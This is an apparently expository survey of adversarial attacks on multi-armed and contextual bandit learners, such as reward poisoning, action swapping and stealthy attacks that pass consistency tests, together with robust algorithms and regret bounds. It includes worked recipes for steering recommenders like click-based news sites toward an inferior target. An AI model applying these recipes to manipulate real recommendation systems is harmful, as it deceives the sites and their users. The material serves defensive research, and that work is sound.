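Suppose for a moment that the attacker does know the true averages. Write $\mu_i$ for the average of a rival arm i and $\mu_\dagger$ for the target's. Whenever the learner chooses the rival, the attacker subtracts

$$\alpha = \max(\mu_i - \mu_\dagger + \varepsilon,\ 0),$$

where ε is a small positive number. It never touches the target's rewards. In the data that reach the learner, every rival now pays at least ε less than the target on average, so any no-regret learner ends up choosing the target in almost every round. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. It requires knowledge that neither side has in practice, but apart from low regret it requires nothing of the algorithm.

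Suppose that on the news site a rival has a click rate of 0.10, the target has a click rate of 0.04, and ε is 0.01. The attacker would then need to lower the rival's click rate by 0.07 on average, which it could do by deleting each click on the rival with probability 0.7.

A learner whose regret grows like log T chooses each non-target arm only on the order of log T times. The attacker lowers rewards only in those rounds, so the total change it makes to rewards also grows like log T. Raising the target's rewards instead would require changes in nearly all T rounds.

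An attacker who doesn't know the average rewards could subtract the same constant from every rival's reward. This works only if the constant is larger than the most by which any rival's average exceeds the target's. A constant that is much too large also works, but it changes the rewards more than necessary. Jun and colleagues designed their attack around the learner's selection rule, whereas Ma and Zhou later gave one that works on any no-regret bandit algorithm.

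### Holding a rival under a ceiling

An ε-greedy learner picks the arm with the highest observed average whenever it isn't exploring at random. The attacker therefore tries to keep the target's average on top at all times. Each time the learner chooses a rival, the attacker subtracts just enough to bring that rival's average down to a ceiling

$$c = \hat\mu_\dagger - 2\beta(N_\dagger), \qquad \beta(N) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}.$$

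Here $\hat\mu_\dagger$ is the target's observed average, $N_\dagger$ the number of times the learner has chosen it, K the number of arms, σ the noise level and δ the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. If the rival has n earlier rewards with an average of $\hat\mu_i$, and the honest new reward is $r^0$, the attacker subtracts

$$\alpha = \max\bigl(n\hat\mu_i + r^0 - (n+1)c,\ 0\bigr).$$

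In one of Jun and colleagues' simulated problems, the rival's mean reward is 1 and the target's is 0, with a noise level of 0.1 and δ = 0.025. After the learner has chosen the target 121 times, the margin 2β is 0.1. If the target's observed average is then 0, the attacker must keep the rival's observed average at or below −0.1. Suppose the rival's first two observed rewards average −0.1 and its third reward is 1 before the attack. The three rewards can total at most −0.3, and the first two total −0.2, so the attacker subtracts 1.1 from the third and the learner receives −0.1.

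As the learner keeps choosing the target, the margin shrinks and the ceiling rises. If the ceiling is −0.05 when the learner next tries the rival, the rival's four rewards may add up to at most −0.2, so the attacker can pass on 0.1 and subtract only 0.9. Any excess it subtracted earlier reduces the amount it has to subtract later.

The margin is 2β because the target's average can fall after the attacker sets the ceiling. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of every arm's unaltered rewards always stays within β of its true value. The target's average may be β too high when the ceiling is set and later fall to β below its true value. The rival's average doesn't change until the learner tries that arm again, so a margin of 2β keeps it below the target's until then.

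The attacker doesn't need to know how often the learner explores, although the attack's cost depends on the exploration rate. For the usual schedule, in which $\epsilon_t$ shrinks like 1/t, the cost grows like the sum of the gaps times log T, as in the oracle attack. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1, the learner chose the inferior target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack. The learner's compulsory first try and its random exploration account for about five of the six rounds in which it didn't choose the target under attack.

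### One large drop against UCB

UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average, so an average slightly below the target's doesn't keep a rival out for long. Jun and colleagues therefore lower the ceiling by a further amount $\Delta_0$. UCB can return to a rival that it has chosen n times only once the bonus makes up for this amount:

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}} \ge \Delta_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \le \frac{9\sigma^2\log t}{\Delta_0^2}.$$

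They prove that, with high probability, UCB chooses each rival at most $2 + 9\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_0^2$ times in T rounds. With a noise level σ of 0.1 and ten million rounds, the bound is 147 choices when $\Delta_0 = 0.1$ and 3 when $\Delta_0 = 1.2$. The larger $\Delta_0$ requires a bigger change to the reward in each of those rounds, but for two arms with a gap of 1 and δ = 0.05, it still lowers the bound on the total change from about 188 to about 9.

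A large drop lasts so long because time enters UCB's bonus only through a logarithm. If a rival has a single reward that lies 1.2 below the target's average, its bonus takes about nine million rounds to make up the difference. At 1.5 below, it takes about 72 billion. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this exponential suppression and proves it for arms with any number of records. Jun and colleagues' simulations of UCB show the pattern, with the attacker making a large change near the start and then hardly any. In a run of ten million rounds, UCB chose the target in all but two, compared with 156 rounds without the attack.

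### What knowing the algorithm buys

An attacker who knows T in advance can set $\Delta_0$ in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. The total change to the rewards then grows like $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, which is slower than the oracle attack's log T. The gaps between the arms add only a fixed amount. Jun and colleagues conclude that an attack built for one algorithm can change the rewards less than the oracle attack does, even though the oracle attacker knows the true averages.

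Part of this advantage comes from holding the oracle attack's ε fixed in the comparison. The paper's appendix shows that if the oracle attacker also knows T and raises ε to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$, its total change to the rewards against UCB also grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$. But a large ε helps only against certain learners. UCB chooses an arm that looks worse by an amount g only about $(\log T)/g^2$ times, so a large apparent gap leaves the attacker far fewer rounds to alter. An ε-greedy learner explores every arm at random however bad it looks. Against that learner, the same large ε would require a larger change in each exploratory round and raise the total from the order of log T to $(\log T)^{3/2}$. Knowing the algorithm helps the attacker because it can then choose how far to lower the rewards for that learner.

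Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T can keep the total change to the rewards to order $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that it can. The attacker replaces the fixed $\Delta_0$ with $3\sigma\cdot 1.1^n$, where n is the number of times UCB has chosen that rival. The drop grows by a tenth with every choice, and once it reaches $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, UCB does not choose the rival again up to round T. UCB therefore chooses each rival at most 15 times in ten million rounds and 18 times in a trillion. The total change to the rewards is of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ plus the sum of the gaps, apart from factors of log log T.

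No attack on UCB can do much better. Suppose UCB has chosen a rival n times, and the rival's true average exceeds the target's by Δ. To keep UCB from returning, the attacker must have lowered the rival's average by the gap plus the bonus, at a total cost of about

$$n\left(\Delta + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}}\right) = n\Delta + 3\sigma\sqrt{n\log T}.$$

This is smallest when n is 1, when the attack cost is of order $\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. Zuo makes the argument rigorous for two arms. For ε-greedy with the usual schedule, random exploration makes the learner choose the rival on the order of log T times, and each choice adds about Δ to the attack cost. The lower bound is therefore Δ log T, and Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy is essentially optimal.

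Zuo at first suggested that UCB was perhaps the easiest algorithm to exploit, in contrast to randomized ones. The later version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), narrows that contrast by also attacking Thompson sampling, which is randomized, with changes to rewards that total about $\sqrt{\log T}$. This total is expected for normally distributed draws, because a draw exceeds its mean by more than $\sqrt{2\log T}$ standard deviations with probability less than $1/T$. Thompson sampling bases its random draws on each arm's past rewards, so a bad enough record keeps an arm from being chosen. ε-greedy ignores past rewards when it explores, so attacking it requires a larger total change to rewards.

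### When rewards have limits

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can report a reward of any size. On a site that counts clicks, σ is one half, and over a million rounds $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ is about 5.6, so the attacker would have to report a negative number of clicks, which any sensible system would reject. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards need a new analysis. Zeng, He and colleagues also object that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings that thousands of real customers submit to a restaurant app, so they study attackers who add fake records instead.

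An attacker with access to the rewards can still attack a click site, but the attack takes longer. Suppose the site has two articles, with click rates of 0.10 and 0.04, and the attacker wants it to show the worse one. The lowest reward the attacker can report is no click, so it deletes every click on the better article. UCB keeps choosing the better article until that article's bonus alone is smaller than the worse article's score, which takes roughly 15,000 choices in a million rounds. The attacker deletes about 1,500 clicks, whereas it would have to add about 60,000 to promote the worse article.

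This works because the target's click rate is above zero. If it were zero, the two articles would look alike, and UCB would choose each about half the time. The planted-record attacks that Zeng and colleagues analyse have to promote the target for the same reason.

### Swapping the action

An attacker who cannot change the reward may still be able to choose which arm produces it by swapping articles, as in Liu and Lai's attack on UCB.

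If the attacker knew which arm was worst, it could substitute that arm whenever the learner chose an arm other than the target. Suppose three articles have click rates of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and the target is the one with 0.04. The learner would see a rate of about 0.01 for both of the other articles, so the target would look best.

Liu and Lai's attacker has to find the worst arm itself, and it does so by running a bandit algorithm in reverse. It files each reward under the arm that really produced it, and it substitutes the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound,

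$$\hat\mu^0_j - \beta(N^0_j),$$

where $\hat\mu^0_j$ is arm j's true record, $N^0_j$ is the number of rewards in it, and β is the same function as before. An arm with little data has a low bound, so the attacker tries it. Arms that are clearly better than the worst drop out. The attacker can learn this while the learner cannot, because only the attacker knows which arm each reward came from.

The number of swaps grows like log T. The attacker cannot make one very large drop, because no arm has a lower average reward than the worst one. UCB must therefore try each rival often enough for the gap between the target and the worst arm to outweigh the bonus. Liu and Lai simulated ten arms with averages from 0.1 to 1.0, a target at 0.2 and a noise level of 0.1. For ten million rounds of this problem, the upper bound from their theorem is about 27,000 swaps, or 0.3 percent of rounds. The number of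 swaps rises steeply as the target's average gets closer to the worst arm's.

The attack fails if the target is the worst arm. Every substitute then has an expected reward at least as high as the target's, so the attacker can at most make a rival look as bad as the target. Liu and Lai prove that no attacker with an attack cost of order log T can then push the number of non-target rounds below the order of $T^\alpha$, for any α smaller than 9/(64K). This guarantee is numerically weak, since with ten arms $T^\alpha$ overtakes log T only at around $10^{187}$ rounds, ignoring constants. The argument about substitutes is a better reason to expect failure, because UCB spreads its choices about evenly over arms that look equal.

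When visitors differ, the worst article may differ from one visitor to the next. Always substituting the worst one would produce rewards that no single weighted sum of the context can fit, and LinUCB's guarantees assume such a sum. In their attack on linear contextual bandits, Liu and Lai therefore mix two substitutes. Let $m_\dagger$ be the target's expected reward for the current visitor and $m_{\min}$ the worst arm's. When the learner chooses a rival, the attacker substitutes the target with probability

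$$\epsilon = \frac{(1-\alpha)m_\dagger - m_{\min}}{m_\dagger - m_{\min}}$$

and the worst arm otherwise. The average reward is then exactly $(1-\alpha)m_\dagger$. If the target pays 0.10, the worst arm 0.02, and α is 0.2, the attacker shows the target three times out of four, and the rival appears to pay 0.08. For every visitor, each rival looks like a copy of the target with its reward reduced by a fifth.

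The attacker must know the true coefficients to compute this probability, and the target must be clearly better than the worst arm for every context. Under these conditions, the number of swaps against LinUCB grows like $\log^2 T$, or $\log^3 T$ if the attacker has to estimate the coefficients. The constants are so large that in Liu and Lai's synthetic experiment the $\log^2 T$ bound allows more than 700,000 swaps in a million rounds, so the evidence for the attack comes from the measured results. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the learner chose the target, without the attack and with it, when the attacker knows the coefficients. The figures are averages over ten runs of a million rounds, with ten arms.

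| Learner | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 0.9 → 98.1 | 1.7 → 91.2 | 1.3 → 96.9 |
| ε-greedy | 0.2 → 98.2 | 0.6 → 97.2 | 0.3 → 98.0 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 0.5 → 98.1 | 1.8 → 90.8 | 1.0 → 95.7 |

The attacker never swaps when the learner chooses the target, so it made swaps in at most 2 to 9 percent of rounds. Thompson sampling did no better than LinUCB against this attack, whereas in Garcelon and colleagues' synthetic test the false contexts hardly moved it towards the target. The two synthetic problems differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the order of events explains the contrast well, because the context attacker had to guess what Thompson sampling would draw, while Liu and Lai's attacker reacts to the arm the learner chose.

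### Attacks that pass a test

Most of these attackers leave an arm's first reward unchanged and then make the arm look much worse. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test for this change. Each time the learner chooses an arm, it computes the arm's average reward so far and puts an interval of ±β around it. Without an attack, all of the arm's intervals very probably contain its true average, so the learner raises an alarm if the intervals have no point in common. The probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

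With ten arms, a noise level of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.36 for a single reward. If a rival arm's first reward is 1, its true average should lie between 0.64 and 1.36. Jun and colleagues' attacker leaves that reward alone but lowers the arm's average below the target's the next time the arm is chosen. If the new average is −0.1, its interval ends at 0.18, which is below 0.64, so the alarm goes off at the attacker's first change. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually caught this attack. It should also catch Liu and Lai's attack on UCB, because that attacker leaves each arm's first reward alone too. In their simulated problem, the best arm's rewards fall from about 1.0 to about 0.1, and without noise the alarm would go off the fourth time that arm is chosen.

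Wang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it sets off the alarm with probability at most δ, whatever the arms' true rewards are. They assume the attacker knows the test and its δ.

This requirement limits how far the attacker can lower the average reward of the first arm that the learner tries. Suppose that arm is a rival and its first reward was $r_1$. To avoid an alarm, the attacker must keep the arm's average at or above $r_1 - \beta(1) - \beta(n)$ after n choices, and in the long run this floor approaches $r_1 - \beta(1)$. If the floor lies above the target's true average, the rival keeps looking better than the target. Wang and colleagues prove that an undetected attacker of UCB must then change the rewards by a total amount proportional to the number of target choices it wants, and they prove a similar limit for ε-greedy. A highly reliable attack is therefore easy to detect when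 the first arm's true average is far above the target's. With the numbers above, if the gap is more than about 0.61, then in at least about 95 percent of long runs the test catches any attack that almost always succeeds.

A stealthy attack is possible if the floor is below the target's average. With a target average of 0.5, for example, the attack can work if the first arm's first reward is 0.7, which gives a floor of 0.34, but not if it is 0.95, which gives a floor of 0.59.

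1. It lets the first arm's first reward through.
2. It lowers the first reward of every other rival to well below $r_1$, and it subtracts the same amount from that rival's reward each time the learner returns to it.
3. Whenever the learner returns to the first arm, it sets the reward so that the arm's average is as low as the test permits.

The cost grows like log T. For the first arm, the attacker cannot use the large drop that makes $\sqrt{\log T}$ possible.

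Step 2 passes the test because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves a record that looks like the honest record of a worse arm. The oracle attack does the same to all rivals, so an attacker who knows the true averages and starts with the first reward always passes. On a click site, an attacker who deletes every click on a rival from launch onwards also leaves a consistent record. Wang and colleagues prove their limit for attackers who must let at least one honest reward through before they know how much to subtract. A site with trustworthy data from before the attack is better protected, because the attacker cannot make the new rewards match the old ones.

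The test also compares each arm's rewards only with other rewards from the same arm. When T is known and UCB tries the target first, Zuo's simplest attack lowers one reward from each rival so much that UCB very probably never pulls that rival again. The test then has only one reward per rival, so it cannot find an inconsistency, however extreme that reward is. Checking that rewards lie in the valid range would catch the attack.

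Some learners are easier to attack stealthily than others. Wang and colleagues construct a randomized algorithm with logarithmic regret, and a stealthy attack that almost always succeeds against it by exploiting special patterns in its choices. For UCB and other algorithms whose regret stays low whenever their averages are accurate, they prove that the first reward still limits stealthy attacks. They do not study what a learner should do after an alarm. That question does not arise for robust algorithms, such as Liu and Lai's version of UCB that tolerates a known number of swaps, because they limit the damage without detecting the attacker.

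## What it costs the learner when the attacker moves second

A robust bandit algorithm has a guaranteed regret bound as long as the attacker's changes total no more than C, the attacker's budget. The damage an attacker can do with a given budget depends on whether it must choose its changes before the learner draws its action or can wait until afterwards.

### Two protocols and two budgets

The corruption model comes from Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. Each round has four steps.

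1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws an honest reward for every arm.
3. The attacker sees these rewards, the probabilities and the learner's earlier choices, and fixes an altered reward for every arm.
4. The learner draws an arm and receives that arm's altered reward.

In the attack model, as Wang and colleagues define it in their work on robust bandits, the choice comes first.

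1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The environment draws an honest reward from that arm.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the reward, and picks an altered reward.
4. The learner receives only the altered reward.

Let $r_t(a)$ be the honest reward of arm a in round t, $\tilde r_t(a)$ the altered one and $a_t$ the learner's choice. The two budgets are

$$C_{\text{corruption}} = \sum_{t=1}^T \max_a |r_t(a) - \tilde r_t(a)|, \qquad C_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{t=1}^T |r_t(a_t) - \tilde r_t(a_t)|.$$

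The first measure counts the attacker's largest change in each round, even if the learner chose another arm, while the second counts only changes to rewards the learner observes.

Lykouris and colleagues give click fraud as an example of corruption. They describe a bot that runs searches to make an advertisement appear and then does not click on it. The bot acts after the learner has chosen the advertisement, so the attack model fits it better than the corruption model. Their example of building work next to a restaurant does fit the corruption model, because the work makes the restaurant less attractive whether or not a site recommends it.

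### The same attack at two prices

Suppose the learner plays a million rounds, and the average reward is 0.7 for the best arm and 0.5 for the second best. To make the learner settle on the second arm, the attacker lowers the first arm's average by 0.4, to 0.3. In the corruption model, an attacker who cannot tell when the learner will choose the best arm has to make this change in every round, for a total corruption of 400,000.

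In the attack model, the attacker changes the reward only when the learner chooses the best arm. Suppose the learner runs UCB1, the standard version of UCB for rewards between 0 and 1. On average, UCB1 chooses an arm that looks worse by a gap $g$ at most about $8\ln T/g^2$ times in $T$ rounds. The attack makes the best arm look worse by 0.2, so the learner chooses it at most about 2,763 times on average, and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of about 1,100. The learner loses 0.2 in nearly all the remaining rounds, for a total regret of nearly 200,000.

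This comparison overstates how much the corruption model protects UCB1. UCB1 is deterministic, so an attacker who can predict its choices needs to alter only the rounds where a change will affect it, and the total corruption is again about 1,100. An attacker in the corruption model needs more only if the learner's choices are partly random.

### Why random exploration helps in only one model

Suppose Exp3 chooses a good arm with probability 0.01, and the attacker raises that arm's loss from 0 to 1. Exp3 divides the loss by that probability, so an attacker who has seen Exp3 choose the arm can add 100 to its estimated total loss with a single change of 1. An attacker who moves first has to make that change in 100 rounds, on average, before Exp3 chooses the arm once, so the same effect takes a total change of 100. Exp3's guarantee requires its estimates to be right on average, and an anticipatory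 adversary can bias them by deciding whether to change a loss after seeing which arm Exp3 chose.

Lykouris and colleagues use random choices to reduce the effect of corruption. They start from active arm elimination, which pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward is clearly below another's. An attacker who corrupts the first O(log T) rounds can make this algorithm permanently drop the best arm.

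Their solution is to run a fast copy and a slow copy of the algorithm together. If the corruption budget is C, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C in each round. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. On average, the slow copy receives a total corruption of about 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives no more than ln(1/δ) + 3, which is 7.6 for δ = 0.01, even if the attacker's corruption totals 1,000. The slow copy needs only slightly wider confidence intervals to tolerate that much corruption.

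If the learner doesn't know C, it runs about $\log_2 T$ copies and uses copy ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A million rounds call for 20 copies, and the tenth runs about once in 1,000 rounds. A copy that is slow enough for the actual corruption eventually corrects all the faster ones. The regret is of order

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*} \frac{KC\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between its average reward and that of arm a. Later algorithms separate the two effects, and Wang and colleagues put the regret that corruption adds to the best of them at order C.

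This defence fails if the attacker sees the learner's choice before acting. Once the fast copy has settled on one arm, any other arm that the learner pulls must come from a slower copy, so the attacker can save its budget for those rounds. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 could then use all of it against a copy that tolerates about eight.

### Widening the confidence intervals

A learner facing the attack model can instead allow for the worst attack. If the attacker's changes to the rewards total at most C, they can move the average of N rewards by at most C/N. Wang and colleagues account for this bound in successive elimination, also called active arm elimination.

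1. Start with all K arms as candidates.
2. Pull each candidate once and update its average.
3. Compute the half-width $w = \sqrt{\log(2KT/\delta)/N} + C/N$, where N is the number of times the learner has pulled each candidate.
4. Drop every candidate whose average is more than 2w below the highest average.
5. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out.

The first term of w covers noise and the second covers tampering. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never drops the best arm, however much the attacker saw before acting. The same widening works against attackers who add fake records, such as those Zeng, He and colleagues studied in 2025. It works because m fake records among N can move the average by at most m/N when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

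In the example with averages of 0.7 and 0.5, take δ = 0.01 and a budget of 1,100, and ignore random noise. Without the extra term, the learner drops the better arm after about 1,980 pulls of each, when the attacker has spent about 790. With the extra term, the better arm would have to trail by 1.3 at that point for the learner to drop it, and it trails by only 0.2. The attacker's budget runs out after 2,750 pulls of the better arm. Honest rewards then raise its average again, and the learner drops the worse arm after about 23,000 pulls of each. The approximate regrets are:

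| Learner | No attack | Attack with a budget of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elimination | 400 | 200,000 |
| Elimination with widened intervals | 3,400 | 4,700 |

The learner therefore loses more when nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues had analysed the same widening for the corruption model, and used their fast and slow copies to avoid this loss.

In general, the learner pulls an arm with gap Δ on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2 + C/\Delta$ times before dropping it, and loses Δ with each pull. The loss per arm is of order $\log T/\Delta + C$, so with K arms the attack adds regret of order $KC$. Lykouris and colleagues' theorem has the larger term $C/\Delta$ for each arm, although they later remark that the division by Δ is unnecessary.

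No algorithm can avoid the factor K. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the attacker has a budget of 1,000. The attacker changes the 1 to a 0 whenever the learner pulls the good arm, so it can make that arm look like the others for 1,000 pulls. After 5,000 rounds, the learner has pulled at least half of the arms no more than 1,000 times each. If the good arm is one of these, the learner has observed only zeros and has lost at least 4,000 in reward by pulling other arms.

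In the corruption model, an attacker who cannot predict the learner's choices has to use 1 unit of its budget in every round to hide the arm. A budget of 1,000 lasts 1,000 rounds, in which the learner can lose at most 1,000. Some loss of order C, where C is the budget, is unavoidable in this model too. If two arms give rewards of 1 and 0, an attacker can make them look identical for C rounds, and a learner that can only guess loses about C/2.

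### Low regret makes a learner cheap to attack

Widened intervals require the learner to know the budget, or at least an upper limit on it. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, show why a learner without this knowledge cannot do as well. Their proof compares two situations with two arms and no noise:

| | Arm A pays | Arm B pays | Attacker |
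|---|---|---|---|
| Without attack | 1/4 | 1/8 | None |
| With attack | 1/4 | 3/8 | Lowers B's reward to 1/8 at every pull |

The learner receives the same rewards in both cases, so it makes the same choices. In the case without an attack, A is the better arm, and each pull of B adds 1/8 to the learner's regret. If that regret is at most R, the learner pulls B at most 8R times. When B is really the better arm, the attacker spends 1/4 at each of those pulls, so a budget of 2R covers the whole run. The learner pulls A in at least T − 8R rounds and loses 1/8 each time.

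For a million rounds and R = 1,000, a budget of 2,000 causes regret of at least 124,000. If a learner's regret without an attack is only 200, a budget of 400 causes slightly more regret, because the learner tests arm B even less often.

The printed proof has a gap because it also changes B's features between the two cases, and a learner in this setting can see the features. Changing the hidden weights instead fixes this, and the argument applies to ordinary bandits either way.

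Wang and colleagues use this kind of result to limit what any algorithm can guarantee. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order $T^\alpha + C^\beta$ without being given the attacker's budget $C$, then $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. An algorithm whose unattacked regret is of order $\sqrt T$ must therefore have a term that grows at least as fast as $C^2$, so an attacker with a budget of order $\sqrt T$ can make its regret linear in $T$. To do the same against the best algorithms for the corruption model, the attacker needs a budget of order $T$.

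This is consistent with the bound of order KC for a known budget, because a learner that allows for C in advance also has higher regret when nobody attacks. In the example with widened intervals, the learner built to withstand a budget of 1,100 had a regret of about 3,400 with no attack.

Lykouris and colleagues prove a weaker result for the corruption model. A learner with logarithmic regret must have a long stretch in which it rarely pulls the arm that looks worse. An attacker who corrupts every round before that stretch can cause regret of order C, but the proof does not show that the same amount of corruption can cause linear regret.

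### When the budget is unknown

Wang and colleagues handle an unknown budget by dividing the run into phases, each twice as long as the one before. The learner computes new averages in each phase and widens the intervals by a guess at the budget. The guess falls as the phases get longer. With ten arms and a million rounds, it stays at 100 for twelve phases and then drops to 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4.

Suppose the attacker's real budget is 50. Apart from a small chance of error, the best arm is safe until the learner's guess of the budget falls to 32. That phase lasts about 82,000 rounds, so a budget of 50 can shift the averages only slightly. The attacker may make the learner drop the best arm, but the proof implies that an arm within about 0.012 of it remains. Later phases can bring similar losses, and together these losses add regret of order $KC^2$. The full bound is of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$,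 up to logarithmic factors.

A simpler approach gives a better bound on paper. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, start from a version of Thompson sampling that draws a number for each arm from a normal distribution. They raise the centre of each distribution by $\bar C/(n+1)$, where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm and $\bar C$ is the budget it allows for. An attacker with no more than that budget cannot push the centre below where the honest rewards would have put it. The raised centre may also make a bad arm look good, but the effect shrinks each time the learner pulls that arm. The expected regret is of order

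$$\sqrt{KT\ln K} + K\bar C + K.$$

If the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget, it sets $\bar C = \sqrt{T\ln K/K}$, which makes the first two terms equal. For ten arms and a million rounds, this covers budgets up to 480 with a bound of about 9,600, before constants. Wang and colleagues' phased algorithm has a bound of about 28,000 for a budget of 50, before constants and logarithms, and the bound exceeds the number of rounds once the budget passes 316. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for known budgets also achieves a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ if the learner sets C to $\sqrt{T/K}$ and stops eliminating arms after a certain number of pulls. Gradually lowering the guess therefore doesn't improve these worst-case bounds, though it might still help in practice.

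Wang and colleagues also propose running several copies that allow for different budgets and choosing among them with a randomized algorithm related to Exp3. They give a bound of order $KC\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee for choosing among copies comes from work on stochastic bandits, so it is less clear that the guarantee holds when an attacker can see which copy the learner has chosen.

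### Arms and visitors with features

In a linear bandit, each arm has a known list of d features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. All arms share the same unknown weights, so a false reward for one arm also distorts the learner's estimates for the others. Bogunovic and colleagues defend such a learner with another phased elimination algorithm. In each phase, it selects a small set of arms whose features together give information about all the weights. It pulls each of these arms a minimum number of times, so no estimate depends on just a few rewards. It then averages each arm's rewards and estimates the weights from those averages.

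With k arms and a known attack budget C, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log k} + Cd^{3/2}\log T$, up to smaller logarithmic factors. If the budget is unknown, the bound gains a term of order $C^2$. In a simulation with 50 arms, five features, 40,000 rounds and an attack budget of 150, the robust algorithm's average regret was similar to that of LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling. The defence helped mainly in the worst two of ten runs, where the regret of LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling kept growing in proportion to time while the robust algorithm's levelled off.

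This algorithm has to pull arms with the same features many times, which is impossible when every visitor brings a new context. For that case, Bogunovic and colleagues analyse a greedy learner that always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward and never explores. If the contexts vary randomly in every direction, its regret is of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_0}\left(\sqrt{dT\log(dT/\delta)} + C\log T\right),$$

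where $\lambda_0$ measures how much they vary. The learner does not need to know C, and there is no $C^2$ term. The argument with two arms doesn't apply here because it requires an arm that the learner rarely tests. When contexts vary enough and all arms share the same weights, the learner keeps getting information about every weight, whichever arm it picks.

In a simulation with a budget of 50, the greedy learner's regret under one attack was still rising steadily after 5,000 rounds when the contexts had no added random variation, but was nearly flat when they had enough. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, object that real systems rarely meet this condition, because a learner sees rewards only for the arms it picks, and the contexts of those arms are a biased selection. Bogunovic and colleagues found that greedy,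 LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from the attacks they tried on film ratings without added variation, but they caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

Another defence changes the regression so that records with a large context count less, since a false reward in those records would move the estimated weights the most. Xu and colleagues use this method in contextual Thompson sampling, following He, Zhou, Zhang and Gu, who introduced it in 2022 for a relative of LinUCB.

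Ding and colleagues also cover attackers who falsify contexts, such as Garcelon and colleagues' attacker, provided that no context exceeds a fixed length. If the learner knows the budget, it uses a larger uncertainty bonus in LinUCB and picks the arm with the highest value of

$$x^\top\hat\theta + (\beta_t + \gamma_t C)\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimate of the shared weights, $V_t$ corresponds to the matrix $A_a$ in the earlier formula, $\beta_t$ is the usual size of the bonus, and $\gamma_t$ is computed from the contexts the learner has stored. The regret is of order $d(C+1)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, whether the attacker changes rewards or contexts.

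When the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget, it splits the run into periods and uses Exp3 to choose a candidate budget (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on) for each one. The leading term of the regret is then $\sqrt d\,(C+1)T^{3/4}$. With five features ($d=5$), a budget of $C=10$ and $T=10^6$ rounds, this is about 780,000 before constants and logarithms. The bound therefore guarantees little for a run of that length, although it does show that the average regret eventually vanishes.

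### An attack that never looks at the learner's choices

An attacker can manipulate a learner with little interference even without watching it. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) describes a three-phase attack in which the attacker moves first and never sees what the learner chooses. The attacker knows that the learner is mean-based, meaning its choice probabilities depend only on each arm's average reward and number of pulls. A higher average must never make an arm less likely to be chosen, and more pulls must never make an arm with a below-best average more likely to be chosen. UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling are all mean-based.

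1. For $C_1$ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0.
2. For $C_2$ rounds, it sets the target's reward to 1 and all others to 0.
3. It stops and leaves all later rewards alone.

The first phase makes all arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying all of them and collects many zeros for the best arm. If the attacker lowered only the best arm's rewards, the learner would soon stop pulling that arm. It would then have collected only a few zeros for the arm, and a few unaltered rewards could offset them later.

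Xu and colleagues tested the attack over 50,000 rounds on a version of UCB that adds $\sqrt{\log T/n}$ to the average of an arm with n pulls. The best arm had a true average of 0.9 and the target 0.8. After the first phase, which took 34 rounds, UCB had recorded 17 rewards of zero for each arm, so the best arm's score was $\sqrt{\log 50{,}000/17}$, or about 0.798. This is just below the target's true average. The second phase took 66 rounds and raised the target's observed average from 0 to about 0.8. From then on, unaltered rewards and the bonus kept the target's score above 0.798, and UCB got no more unaltered rewards from the best arm to correct its record. In the simulation, it almost never chose the best arm again, and its regret was about 5,000.

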